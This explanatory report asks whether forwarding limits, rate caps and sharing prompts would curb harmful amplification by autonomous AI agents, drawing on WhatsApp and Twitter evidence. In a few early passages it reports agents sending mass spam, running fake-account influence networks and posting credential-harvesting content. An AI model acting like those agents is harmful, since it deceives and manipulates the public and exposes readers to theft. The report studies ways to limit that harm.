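# Would friction and reach caps on autonomous AI agents curb harmful amplification?

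## What are friction and reach caps, and how could they stop something from spreading?

Since the late 2010s, messaging apps and social networks have tried to slow the spread of false and abusive material by making it harder to pass on. They have limited how many chats a message can go to at once, asked people a question before they post, and held back posts that spread too fast. People did most of the sharing that these measures targeted, but software now does some of it. This raises the question of whether the same measures would restrain programs that post and send messages on their own.

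### AI agents and harmful amplification

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as posting or messaging, with little or no human approval of each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, and one operator may run many agents. Researchers differ on how much independence the term requires. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files, uses it for a language-model-powered entity that plans and acts towards goals over many steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only those that can do most of their tasks independently, even if they rely on a person for critical decisions. Having a person approve every outgoing message already slows an agent down, so limits matter most for agents that can send messages without approval.

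Agents of this kind are already in use. In September 2026, agents on iLands, a platform where users set up agents to earn money from odd jobs, were emailing unsolicited offers to journalists, lawyers and academics. One recipient, the New York University bioethicist Jeff Sebo, counted about 40 such emails in a week, as Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*. The platform's founder said a review had found no platform directive or human orchestration behind the emails. iLands added an unsubscribe link and said it was still reviewing rate limits. Other operators had political aims. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, described a New York Times investigation into Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and two private Israeli firms. Hundreds of agents had opened networks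 of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events.

Harmful amplification is the spread of false, abusive or manipulative content to many more people or agents than its source could reach alone. It requires other people or agents to relay the message to their own audiences. The iLands emails were a nuisance but not amplification, because each went straight from an agent to its recipient, who had no reason to pass it on.

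### The measures

Friction is anything that makes an action slower or more effortful without forbidding it. The CAPTCHA, the small puzzle that a website sets before it accepts a form, is a familiar case. Designers normally try to remove friction, but Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, argue that some of it protects users, and most of the everyday examples below come from their survey of what platforms have tried. A sharing prompt is a message that asks a person to pause, read or reconsider before sharing, such as Instagram's "Are you sure you want to post this?" (The text that tells a language model what to do, which people also call a prompt, is an instruction.)

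Caps are stricter than friction because they forbid an action past a certain point. A rate cap is an enforced limit on how many actions an account may take in a given period, such as Twitter's limits on automated tweeting. A breadth cap limits how many recipients one share can reach. WhatsApp, for example, lets users forward a message to at most five chats at once. A depth cap limits how many times in succession a message can be passed on, so an email marked "do not forward" has a depth cap of zero. The term "reach cap" covers breadth caps, depth caps and limits on the total audience of a post or account.

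Depth caps are harder to enforce than breadth caps. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) points out that some platforms do not track whether a message is new or forwarded, whereas any platform can count its recipients. A determined user can get around a breadth cap by sending the same message again to different contacts, but the extra work still adds some friction.

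A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or halts activity once a measurement crosses a threshold. The name comes from the household switch that cuts the current when too much flows. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) considers a version in which a viral post could not gather more than a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approved it.

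### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that each case produces. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. In the simplest case described in *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (Bouros, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), R is the number of people each case comes into contact with multiplied by the probability that a contact passes the infection on. For online content, R is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces.

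Suppose a sharer forwards a message to k chats with 10 people in each, and each of those people forwards it in turn, to k chats of their own, with probability 0.02. Then

R = k × 10 × 0.02.

With 20 chats, R is 4, so one sharer leads to 4 more, then 16, then 64. With 5 chats, R is 1, and each sharer leads to one more on average. With a single chat, R is 0.2, so it takes five sharers to produce one more. The probability that a reader forwards the message matters as much as the number of chats, and it depends largely on the content. A more alarming message, which one reader in ten passes on, still has an R of 5 under a five-chat limit.

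| Chats per forward (k) | People exposed | R if 2% forward | R if 10% forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |

*The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez, 2023) proves the general rule for this kind of model, called a branching process. A falsehood has some chance of spreading without end only if the probability of sharing it exceeds 1 divided by the average number of people each sharer exposes, which means that each sharer produces more than one new sharer on average (R > 1). If R is exactly 1, the falsehood eventually dies out. If R is above 1, it can still die out because the first few sharers may not reach anyone who passes it on. For the 2% message, the paper's formula gives about a one in five chance of dying out when each sharer uses ten chats (R = 2), and about one in fifty with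 twenty chats (R = 4).

A modest cap can remove most of the sharing of a message even when R is already below 1, as it is for much of what circulates. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the trees of retweets in two datasets and counted how many further retweets each retweet led to. The average was 0.90 for web links posted in October 2010 and 0.46 for hashtags about Ireland's same-sex marriage referendum in 2015. The first figure may be somewhat high, since the sampling favoured links with larger cascades. When R is below 1, a sharer and everyone downstream total 1/(1 − R) people on average. That is 10 people when R is 0.90, and halving R to 0.45 reduces it to fewer than 2.

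The measures act on different parts of this arithmetic. A breadth cap lowers k. Sharing prompts and other friction lower the probability of forwarding if the sharer heeds them or gives up. A depth cap leaves R unchanged but cuts off later generations. If R is 4 and a message can be passed on three times, the total stops at 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 sharers. A circuit breaker caps the total until someone has reviewed the content.

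### Slowing spread and stopping it

Unlike the other measures, a rate cap changes the time each generation of sharing takes, which is not part of R. Suppose a message with an R of 2 starts with one sharer, and each generation takes an hour. After a day it has reached generation 24, which has 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, new sharers. If a rate cap stretches each generation to six hours, the message reaches only generation 4 in a day, with 16 new sharers.

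Despite this apparent success, R is still 2, so the same 16.8 million new sharers appear by the end of the sixth day. Bouros and colleagues show this formally with an expression for R that does not contain the time between one case and the next, although the speed of growth depends on that time. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains that R describes spread per generation, so converting it to spread per day requires the interval between generations.

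So delay helps only if something else happens in the time gained, such as people losing interest. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) tracked images through public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and found that 80% of the images lasted no more than two days. If everyone lost interest in the message above after two days, the slowed version would end at generation 8, with 256 new sharers. The fast version would have reached everyone it could long before then.

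Slowing the spread can also give moderators time to respond. Suppose they need twelve hours to notice the message and disable forwarding. At one generation an hour, 8,191 people will have shared it by then, including the first. At one generation every six hours, 7 will have. De Freitas Melo and colleagues found a similar window in their simulation, where content that circulated for at least 100 time steps reached over half of the users. They suggest that a platform could disable forwarding for that item at around step 50. If no one intervenes and the content does not go stale, a rate cap only delays the spread.

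Rate caps leave R unchanged when the sharer can wait and still complete every share, but a tight enough rate cap becomes a breadth cap when content has a short life. If an account may forward twice a day and a message interests people for two days, the account can forward it at most four times. If it would otherwise have forwarded the message twenty times, R falls.

All of these sums rest on simplifications, most obviously that no two audiences overlap. If the number of new sharers doubled every generation, it would exceed the number of people on Earth by generation 33, so the model must fail well before then. In practice, chats have members in common, and a growing share of recipients have already seen the message. Gomez and colleagues accept this limit and treat branching processes as a good description of the early stages only. *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and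 prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024) illustrates that, on a finite network, a message with an R above 1 reaches a sizeable part of the population and then runs out of new people. Large totals from the simple formula are best read as upper bounds.

The calculations also assume that all sharers are equal and use their full allowance. If 95 of every 100 sharers instead forward to one chat, the other 5 forward to twenty, and 10% of readers pass the message on, R is 1.95. A five-chat limit doesn't affect the 95, but still lowers R to 1.2. Caps on breadth reduce spread mainly by limiting the heaviest sharers, and have very little effect where there are none.

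The probability of forwarding also varies. Gleeson and colleagues found a better fit to their data by assuming that users who follow more accounts are less likely to retweet any given item, because their attention is limited. If a cap reduces the number of messages in everyone's feed, each remaining message may therefore get a little more attention, and R may fall slightly less than the cap alone would imply.

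### Volume, harmful share and harm

R counts sharers regardless of what they share. A cap might change the number of messages, the proportion that are harmful, or the harm they cause, and a cap that reduces one of these may not reduce the others.

Volume is the easiest outcome to change. Jahn and colleagues built a simulated social network in which friction blocked some re-shares regardless of their quality. This reduced the number of posts but did not change their average quality. Quality rose only when the simulated users also learned from the interruption and began to choose posts for quality over appeal. If every interrupted user learned, blocking one in ten attempted re-shares raised average quality by more than a third, and heavier friction brought no further gain. That result depends on the learning built into the model, and the University of Copenhagen (2025) described a test in real-world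 settings as the next step. Evidence from live platforms can come from randomised trials or from natural experiments, which rely on a change that the researchers did not assign, such as a new platform rule.

Reducing the number of posts is still useful even if the same share of them is harmful, but it also removes harmless posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as harmful. A cap that halved all posting there without changing the harmful share would have removed about 20,900 harmful posts and about 93,400 harmless ones.

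Jackson and colleagues show that a cap that ignores content can still improve the mix of accurate and distorted messages people hear, if messages pick up errors or deliberate distortions each time someone relays them. If everyone hears from four other people and messages travel up to three steps, each person has 84 sources, and 64 of them (76%) are three steps away, where distortion is worst. If everyone hears from only two people, each person has 14 sources, and 8 of them (57%) are that far away. People hear less, but a larger share of it comes from close by. A depth cap, which limits the number of steps, has the same effect more directly. The argument doesn't apply to a story that was false when it was written and that each sharer copies exactly, because it is as false at the first step as at the third.

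Reducing the volume of posts does not necessarily reduce harm. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, but that whether such campaigns move public opinion remains an open question. IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms in the New York Times investigation, gave its agents 10,000 purchased accounts, of which about 1,000 worked. According to The Jerusalem Post, its co-founder said that the comments the agents left to boost engagement were not very successful. He has some reason to play down their effect, since he maintains that the project was defensive research. But if he is right, a cap on those accounts would have cut a lot of volume and very little harm. Harm can also occur at low volume. Some of the Moltbook posts tried to harvest login credentials, and a post like that does damage as soon as it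 fools one reader, at a volume too low to trigger any rate cap.

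## Did limits on message forwarding slow misinformation?

The best-known breadth cap is WhatsApp's limit on forwarding. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. The company therefore can't find and delete false ones, and has to use measures that don't depend on content. It has tightened the forwarding limit three times since 2018, but most of the evidence on the effect comes from the company itself or from models.

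### From 256 chats to one

In the first version of WhatsApp, a user could forward a message to 256 chats at once. In July 2018 the company began a test that cut this to 20 chats worldwide and to five in India, its largest market. Since May, rumours had contributed to roughly a dozen deaths in mob violence in India, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2018), and the Indian government had threatened to sue. In India the company also added friction by removing the quick-forward button beside images, videos and audio.

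WhatsApp extended its five-chat forwarding limit worldwide in January 2019. *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages* (Meyer, 2019) linked the killings in India to rumours of child abduction. It also quoted WhatsApp's conclusion from a six-month test that the limit had "significantly reduced forwarded messages around the world".

The next change came in April 2020, early in the pandemic. Once a message had gone through more than five forwards, a user could send it on to only one chat at a time. The company said that forwarding had increased significantly, that users found it overwhelming and that it could contribute to misinformation. The technology site MacRumors reported that one hoax of the time, which blamed the pandemic on 5G networks, had probably led people to burn or vandalise at least 20 phone masts in Britain.

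The 2020 rule is a breadth cap that tightens as a message is forwarded more times. In the earlier example, where one reader in ten passes on an alarming message, five rounds of forwarding under the five-chat limit produce 3,125 new sharers in the last round. The one-chat limit then keeps each later round at about that size. The rule doesn't affect the early rounds, so a hoax can still reach a lot of people before the tighter limit applies.

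All of these limits apply to the number of chats, and a chat can be a group. In 2019, a WhatsApp group could have at most 256 people. The table shows how many other people one forward could reach if every chat was a full group and the groups had only the sender in common.

| Chats per forward | Where and when it applied | Most people one forward could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Original limit | 65,280 |
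| 20 | Outside India, July 2018 to January 2019 | 5,100 |
| 5 | India from July 2018, worldwide from January 2019 | 1,275 |
| 1 | Much-forwarded messages from April 2020 | 255 |

A cap on the number of chats a message can be forwarded to limits its reach less as groups get larger. In November 2026 WhatsApp raised the maximum group size from 1,024 members to 1,500, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026). A much-forwarded message that can go to only one chat can now reach 1,499 other people, more than five full groups could hold in 2019. Most groups are presumably far from full, but people who want to spread something widely are the most likely to seek out large ones.

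### What the company's figures leave open

WhatsApp said forwards fell by 25% after the five-chat limit, according to IIC's *WhatsApp limits message forwarding* (2020), which cites MIT Technology Review. The company also reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages after the April 2020 change.

The 25% figure is smaller than the limit might suggest. If every forward had gone to the full 20 chats, a limit of five would have removed 75% of the copies. If instead one forward in 40 went to 20 chats and the rest went to one chat each, the limit would have removed about 25% of the copies while affecting only that one forward in 40. This is only a guess, because the company hasn't said whether it counted copies or acts of forwarding, but it fits the earlier point that breadth caps work mainly on the heaviest sharers.

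Neither figure measures misinformation. Poynter noted that, because of the encryption, not even WhatsApp can see where and when a particular item goes viral. Nobody knows, then, whether the missing forwards were hoaxes or harmless messages. Hoaxes may have fallen by more than harmless messages, since people may send them to more chats, or by less, since someone determined to spread a hoax will put up with more trouble than someone passing on a joke.

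The figures also lack a comparison group. WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages less than two weeks before the first test of the limits, and the label may have discouraged some forwarding by itself. Demand for forwarding also changed, with the company describing a significant increase in the same month that the 25% fall was in the news. A before-and-after count can't separate the effect of the limit from the effects of these changes.

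### Workarounds

The counts also exclude content that people kept sending without using the forward function. In Brazil, fact-checkers saw users save images and videos and resend them as if they were original, which removed the "forwarded" label. Govindraj Ethiraj, founder of the Indian fact-checking project Boom Live, told Poynter that making forwarding more cumbersome was a step in the right direction, but that people would find workarounds wherever they had an incentive.

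Poynter (2019) described a surge in Brazil while the five-chat limit was already in force. The education minister had defended a 30% budget cut by claiming that universities were scenes of debauchery. Within 24 hours, the circulation of old, out-of-context images of nude students on WhatsApp rose by 950%. The article also cited press reports from the 2018 election that paid campaigners had sent bulk messages to lists of phone numbers, perhaps using foreign numbers to get around WhatsApp's spam restrictions.

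Sending a copy as a new message undermines the 2020 rule more than the simple five-chat limit, because the rule depends on a count attached to the message. The copy's count presumably restarts at zero, with five chats available at every step. Forwarding the same message again to other chats gets around both limits, though MacRumors noted that after April 2020 this took a lot more "repetitive manual effort". A program that sends messages automatically removes almost all of that effort.

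### A simulation on real groups

Because they could not see private messages, de Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated the limits on a network of real public groups. They joined political groups through open invitation links and collected what members posted from 60 days before a national election to 15 days after it. The data covered about 390,000 users in 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia. The researchers tracked about 784,000 distinct images, which people usually share unaltered, and matched copies with a fingerprinting method. Nearly 80% of the images appeared only once, while a few appeared more than 100 times.

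They then linked any two groups that had a member in common. In India, 93% of the groups belonged to a single connected network, in which two groups were about three steps apart on average. The figure was 65% in Brazil and 55% in Indonesia, with similar distances. Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, told Poynter that the team had not expected the groups to be so well connected.

The simulation used an epidemic model with three states. A susceptible user has not seen the message, an exposed user has received it but not shared it, and an infected user has shared it. Each run starts with one infected user, chosen at random, who sends the message to some of his or her groups. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed, some of them go on to share it, and the process repeats. Three parameters control a run:

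- Virality (α) is the probability that a user who has seen the message shares it.
- Exposition (β) is the rate at which exposed users become infected. The paper's definitions of α and β overlap a good deal, and a higher value of either means more sharing.
- The forward limit (φ) is the largest number of groups to which an infected user can send the message.

The team ran the model with forward limits of 5, 20 and 256. Exposure grew very fast under all three, and a message could spread through the whole network within about 60 steps. The tighter limits slowed the spread only slightly in that comparison. The effect looked larger when the researchers varied virality from 0.001 to 1 and measured how long a message took to infect everybody. They reported that spread was about ten times slower in that test, but they concluded that low limits delayed it by a factor of up to about 100 compared with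 the original limit of 256. Highly viral content still reached the entire network quickly.

The effect may have been weak partly because a limit of five groups doesn't restrict a user who belongs to three. Most users in the data were in few groups, while some in India were in more than 300, so only a well-connected minority would have had to forward less.

The finding that limits delay but do not stop a message depends partly on the model's design. Its basic version has no state for people who have lost interest. Exposed users can still share later, so the message eventually infects everyone in a connected network, whatever the limit. The researchers therefore added a maximum lifetime, after which all sharing stops. With forwarding limited to five groups and α and β both at 0.1, a message that lasted 150 steps usually infected almost everyone.

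In real time, messages spread at very different speeds in different countries. The team converted steps into minutes using waiting times from the image data. With one conversion method, a message reached 60% of users in India within 200 minutes. In Indonesia, reaching 80% took more than two weeks with every method. Since most images lasted no more than two days, the five-group limit would have left an image plenty of time to spread in the Indian groups and much less in the Indonesian ones.

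In India, more than half of the repeat posts of an image came within ten minutes of the previous one, compared with about a fifth in Brazil and Indonesia. When the researchers looked for the reason by hand, they found more automated, spam-like behaviour in the Indian data, which makes the difference relevant to AI agents. Sharing was faster in India than in Brazil even though India had the stricter limit. India had limited forwarding to five chats since July 2018, before its data begin in March 2019, whereas the Brazilian data come from late 2018, when the limit there was still 20. The two countries differ in too many ways for this to count against the limit, but it is what one would expect if automated accounts could work around it.

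The simulation covers only public political groups, and most WhatsApp conversations are private. The researchers call their results a lower bound on how far messages can spread, because the full network has more connections than they could see. But members of political groups are probably more willing than the average user to forward political material, so the results may overstate how easily a hoax would spread through family chats.

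Given these results, de Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest a quarantine, in which WhatsApp would temporarily disable forwarding for suspect users and content, especially around elections. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) proposes a narrower restriction that would block forwarding only of images that fact-checkers have already found to be false. This would spare harmless messages, but as the paper acknowledges, its benefit is limited because fact-checkers must review an image first.

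### The missing field study

No independent study appears to have measured how WhatsApp's forwarding limits affected misinformation. In 2019, de Freitas Melo and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence so far that the restrictions were effective. The closest substitutes are studies of other platforms, where researchers can see the posts.

WhatsApp created the conditions for a natural experiment. For six months India had a limit of five while most of the world had 20, and then the rest of the world moved to five. A researcher with data from public groups before and after each change could have compared how images spread in India and elsewhere. The data would have had to begin before July 2018, but the earliest of the three collections, from Brazil, began that August. The comparison would have been much better evidence than a company's count of forwards, although India also lost its quick-forward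 button when its limit took effect and had an election campaign in the spring of 2019.

### When a cap improves what people learn

A cap could also help by changing the mix of true and false messages that people receive. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022) work out when that happens in *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth*, using a model in which nobody has to judge which messages are true. Their model extends the earlier point that distant sources are less reliable because each relay can introduce an error.

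In one of their examples, such an error began with a tweet about a "street style shooting" for an advertisement at Oxford Circus in London. Within minutes, other users had turned it into a warning about a shooting in progress. Some changes are deliberate, as when people pass on the version that suits their ideology.

In the model, a claim is either true or false, and messages about it travel along chains of people to a learner, who believes the version that most of the messages carry. At each step, a message may be lost or may flip between true and false, and flips may be more likely in one direction than the other. Whether a cap helps depends on this difference. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a message from any distance is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the learner tends to be right. If errors run mostly one way, messages from far away tend towards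 the version that the errors favour, whether or not it is correct, so receiving more of them makes the learner more confident but no better informed.

The paper gives a formula for the distance at which this happens. Let b be the larger of the two flip rates and a the smaller. In the worse case, when the facts go against the favoured version, messages are more often true than false up to a distance of

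T = [log(1/2) + log(1 − a/b)] / log(1 − a − b).

T is about 7.5 steps when the flip rates are 10% and 3%, and about 10 when they are 10% and 7%. It grows without limit as the two rates become equal. A platform that can count steps should block messages beyond T. The remaining messages are then each more likely to be true than false, so the platform has no reason to limit breadth as well.

A worked example in the paper shows how a depth cap can make most messages true while also removing many true ones. Each person hears from three others, no messages disappear, and each step has a 15% chance of turning a true message false. False messages never become true again. The first step is the source's own reading of the facts. A message is still true 52% of the time after four steps and 44% after five. Without a cap, the learner hears 58 true messages and 63 false ones, and most of the false ones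 come from the outermost layer. A cap that removes this layer cuts 36 true messages and 45 false ones, leaving 22 true and 18 false.

The paper's picture of a breadth cap, under which each person hears from only two others, shows 19 true messages and 12 false. This misleadingly makes the breadth cap look better than the depth cap. The paper's own formula gives an average of about 16 true and 15 false for such a cap, so the picture seems to show a lucky draw.

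A platform that can't count steps has to fall back on a breadth cap, which never excludes distant messages altogether. If k is the number of people to whom each person passes a message and p is the chance that it survives each relay, then in a network with no depth limit, true messages outnumber false ones only if

p × k < (1 − 2b) / (1 − a − b).

The right-hand side is never more than 1. With flip rates of 10% and 3% it is 0.92, so if one message in five survives each relay, k must stay below 4.6. The product p × k is equivalent here to the reproduction number, so a breadth cap reliably improves the mix only if it is tight enough to make messages die out. WhatsApp's five-chat limit would not be tight enough for a message that readers were eager to share.

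WhatsApp's 2020 rule suggests that the choice between the two kinds of cap is less stark in practice than in theory. Although the app is encrypted, it can count how many times users have forwarded a message with the forward button. It therefore has the information it needs for a depth cap, although the workarounds described above would weaken that cap in the same way.

How much of this applies to actual misinformation depends on how often messages change as people forward them, and the WhatsApp simulation tracked images because they usually do not change. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of online memes in which one meme, reposted more than 470,000 times, had a mutation rate of around 11%, so text may fit the model better than pictures do. They also mention ways the model could mislead. People who tend to distort messages in the same direction may cluster together, in which case a cap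 could cut a learner off from the groups that would have corrected the error. But caps may also discourage people from inventing hoaxes if they can no longer hope the hoaxes will go viral, a benefit the model leaves out. And a platform that profits from message traffic may prefer a looser cap than the one best for its users.

### Limits on messages to people who do not reply

WhatsApp's newer limits apply to unsolicited messages, not forwards. In March 2025 it announced a test of monthly limits on broadcasts, which send one message separately to many contacts. Gülen (2025) reported that individuals would get at least 30 broadcasts a month and that businesses would pay for customised messages beyond the first 250. By 2026 the free allowance was around 35 a month and varied by region, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp for iOS 26.19.77*.

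In October 2025 the company said it would also test a monthly cap on messages to people who have not answered. MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) described the test as covering both individuals and businesses in several countries, with different limits to see which worked best. Every message to a new contact counts toward the cap until that person replies, which takes the earlier messages off the count. The app warns senders who are close to the limit, and those who reach it can still answer incoming messages and continue existing chats. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.31.5* added that users would be able to request an exception, for example to invite people to an event.

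A year later, a numerical limit began to appear. In October 2026, *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?*, in the Colombian regional newspaper El Pilón, reported that some users could start only 150 new chats a month, under a controlled rollout that had begun in September. Pulzo's *WhatsApp limita a 150 el número de chats nuevos* (2026) gives the same number for personal accounts but dates the measure to 2024. Neither report makes clear whether a chat still counts toward the limit once the recipient replies. If it does, WhatsApp has moved from limiting unwanted messages to limiting all new chats, which is simpler to enforce but also restricts people whose messages are welcome.

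Since 7 October 2025, WhatsApp has applied a single messaging limit to all the phone numbers in a company's account, rather than a separate limit to each number, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits* (2025). A new account's limit starts at 250 and can rise in stages to 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and then unlimited. To move up, a business must send what WhatsApp considers high-quality messages and have used at least half of its allowance in the past week. The increase then takes effect within six hours, according to Meta's *Messaging Limits*. A company with a good record can therefore have its cap removed, and has a reason to send more messages until then.

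A cap that depends on replies has an advantage over the forwarding limits because replies are a sign of whether recipients wanted the message, and WhatsApp can detect them without reading anything. Such a cap would have limited something like the iLands agents, which wrote to large numbers of strangers who mostly had no reason to answer. It would do little about a rumour that spreads through family groups and among friends, because messages in existing chats do not count towards the cap. Senders also get their allowance back if they provoke a reply, even an angry one. WhatsApp does not seem to have published results from any of these tests. In *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies*, Mendes judged the company's earlier measures against spam only partly effective, because spammers usually found ways around them quickly.

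## Do prompts before sharing change what people share?

Unlike a forwarding limit, a sharing prompt leaves the choice to the user, so it can curb harmful amplification only if it changes what people decide to share. Prompts that just add a step before sharing have mostly reduced sharing of every kind, including reliable news. Prompts that ask users to think about whether a post is true have reduced the sharing of false posts in particular, but only by a few percent in tests on real platforms.

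### Adding a step

In June 2020 Twitter began asking some users of its Android app to open an article before they retweeted it. *Read before you RT* (Wagner, 2020) reported that the aim was to discourage misinformation and encourage more thoughtful conversation. Users could still retweet without reading the article. That September the company announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. They also opened articles before retweeting 33% more often, and some held off from retweeting, according to Matyus in *Twitter's experiment to get you to read stories actually worked*.

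These figures measure reading, and their implications for misinformation are unclear. If a headline misrepresents an accurate article, someone who opens the article may notice and decide not to share it. If the article itself is false, opening it could just as well persuade the reader to share it. Twitter ran the test itself and did not say how many people decided not to share, or whether the articles they didn't share were worse than the ones they did.

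Twitter made a bigger change on 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election. It altered the retweet button to open a quote tweet, a retweet with a box for the user's own comment. Users could still post a plain retweet by leaving the box empty, but this took one more tap than before. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while the two combined fell by 20%.

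Those three percentages are only consistent if about 94 of every 100 shares were plain retweets before the change. About 22 of the 94 then disappeared, and fewer than two additional quote tweets took their place, so most of the people who stopped retweeting didn't share at all. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter dropped the prompt on 16 December because it had not produced the thoughtful commentary the company wanted.

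That outcome counts against one of the main arguments for friction. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The case against efficiency* that social media sacrifices deliberation for speed, and that designs which slow people down could restore some of that deliberation. The quote-tweet prompt did slow people down, but a one-word comment shows little sign of deliberation. Twitter itself attributed the slower spread of misleading information to "an overall reduction in the amount of sharing".

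### Which news lost out

Whether an overall drop in sharing is good enough depends on which posts people stop sharing. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) treated the change as a natural experiment and examined more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets. Retweets of the outlets' posts fell by over 15% on average just after the new button appeared. This is better evidence than Twitter's totals because they could compare outlets with each other as well as the weeks before and after.

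Ershov and Morales sorted the outlets using third-party ratings of factual reliability. If the extra step had made people more careful, as Twitter had hoped, unreliable outlets should have lost the most retweets, but they did not. In an early working paper (2021), Ershov and Morales concluded that sharing had fallen relatively more for the highly factual outlets. In a later column, they wrote more cautiously that the effect on unreliable outlets was no larger than on the others and, if anything, smaller.

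Retweets fell by around 20% for left-wing outlets but by only 5% for right-wing ones. If a liberal and a conservative outlet had each been getting 1,000 retweets, the conservative outlet's share of their combined total would have risen from half to about 54%, though no one intended this. The difference by politics may partly overlap with the difference by rating, if the outlets with poor ratings were also more often conservative.

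Several possible explanations failed to account for the political gap, including bots, the tone of the tweets, how likely they were to go viral and whether the outlet had criticised big technology companies. Data on individual users suggested that conservatives were simply more likely to carry on sharing as before. The same pattern appeared in tweets about sport, where posts by college football teams in mostly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than posts by teams in Democratic counties.

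Outlet ratings don't distinguish accurate stories from false ones, and unreliable outlets publish many accurate stories while good ones make mistakes. Users might therefore have stopped sharing each outlet's false stories without this showing up in the averages, but nothing in the results suggests that they did. The prompt also reduced visits from Twitter to the outlets' websites, especially those of liberal outlets, so some people read less news because others had shared less of it.

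### Reminding people about accuracy

The case for accuracy reminders starts from a gap between what people believe and what they share. In survey experiments by the psychologists Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and their colleagues, participants rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones, but a headline's truth had little effect on whether they would share it. Most participants also said it was important to share only accurate news. The researchers concluded that other concerns, such as how friends will react to a post, distract people from accuracy. If so, reminding people to think about accuracy should reduce the sharing of falsehoods without anyone having to identify them first.

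In a study published in 2021, Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had been sharing low-quality news, asking them to judge the accuracy of a single headline. The quality of the news these users shared afterwards improved. The trial was fairly small, and a platform would be unlikely to deliver reminders by private message.

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports two much larger trials in which the reminders replaced ordinary ads. A research team at Meta ran the Facebook trial on about 33 million US users in January and February 2023. Over three weeks, the treated users saw an average of 3.2 reminders, while the control group saw normal ads in the same slots. Some reminders were images with tips for thinking critically, and some were nine-second videos that encouraged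 people to check accuracy. Others asked users how much accuracy mattered to them or stated that 88% of Americans considered it important.

The main outcome was whether a user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first reminder. The team identified misinformation using fact-checkers, a panel of ordinary users and Facebook's own classifier. Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the reminder reduced the probability of sharing any by 2.6%. This is a relative reduction, and sharing misinformation was already rare, so it amounts to at most about six people in every 10,000. The reminder had no detectable effect on the other 93.5% of the sample, who had not shared misinformation that week.

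The effect was small but, unlike that of the quote-tweet prompt, it was selective. People who had recently shared misinformation posted about 3% fewer pieces of it in that hour. Their other posts fell by about 0.6%, indistinguishable from no change, and the difference between the two declines was statistically significant.

An academic team ran the Twitter trial between October 2021 and April 2022, with 75,763 users in four experiments. The treated users were meant to see about three reminder ads a day for at least eight days. In the three experiments on active users who had recently shared low-quality content, such sharing fell by 3.7%. Only about 60% of the treated users saw any of the ads, and the researchers estimate that sharing fell by 6.3% among those who did. The fourth experiment, on users who had not recently shared such content, found no significant effect, and there was also none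 when all four experiments were pooled.

The Twitter trial is weaker evidence of selectivity. Other sharing again hardly changed, but the trial found no significant effect on the proportion of users' tweets that were low quality. The team also had to classify most retweets by the quality rating of the website they linked to, which has the same drawback as Ershov and Morales's outlet ratings.

Lin and colleagues argue that even effects this small could matter, because when one person decides not to share a post, that person's followers never get the chance to share it. The size of this knock-on effect depends on the reproduction number (R). Suppose that everyone who might share a false post became 2.6% less likely to do so. For the 2010 web links, with an R of 0.90, the average total would fall from 10 sharers to 8.1, a drop of 19%. For the 2015 hashtags, with an R of 0.46, the total would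 fall by only about 2%. A post with an R of 4 would drop to an R of 3.9 and still go viral. These calculations generously assume that every potential sharer has seen a reminder within the past hour.

### Replications

Other researchers have questioned whether accuracy prompts work on US conservatives, who in several studies share more misinformation than liberals do. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel, Rathje and colleagues from both sides of that dispute pooled their data from 21 studies with 27,828 participants and agreed in advance on 70 ways of analysing them. In all 70, the prompts improved discernment, the difference between people's willingness to share true news and false news, and this held for Republicans too. Because sceptics helped design the analysis, the result is hard to attribute to the enthusiasm of the method's inventors. However, it rests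 mainly on what people said they would share.

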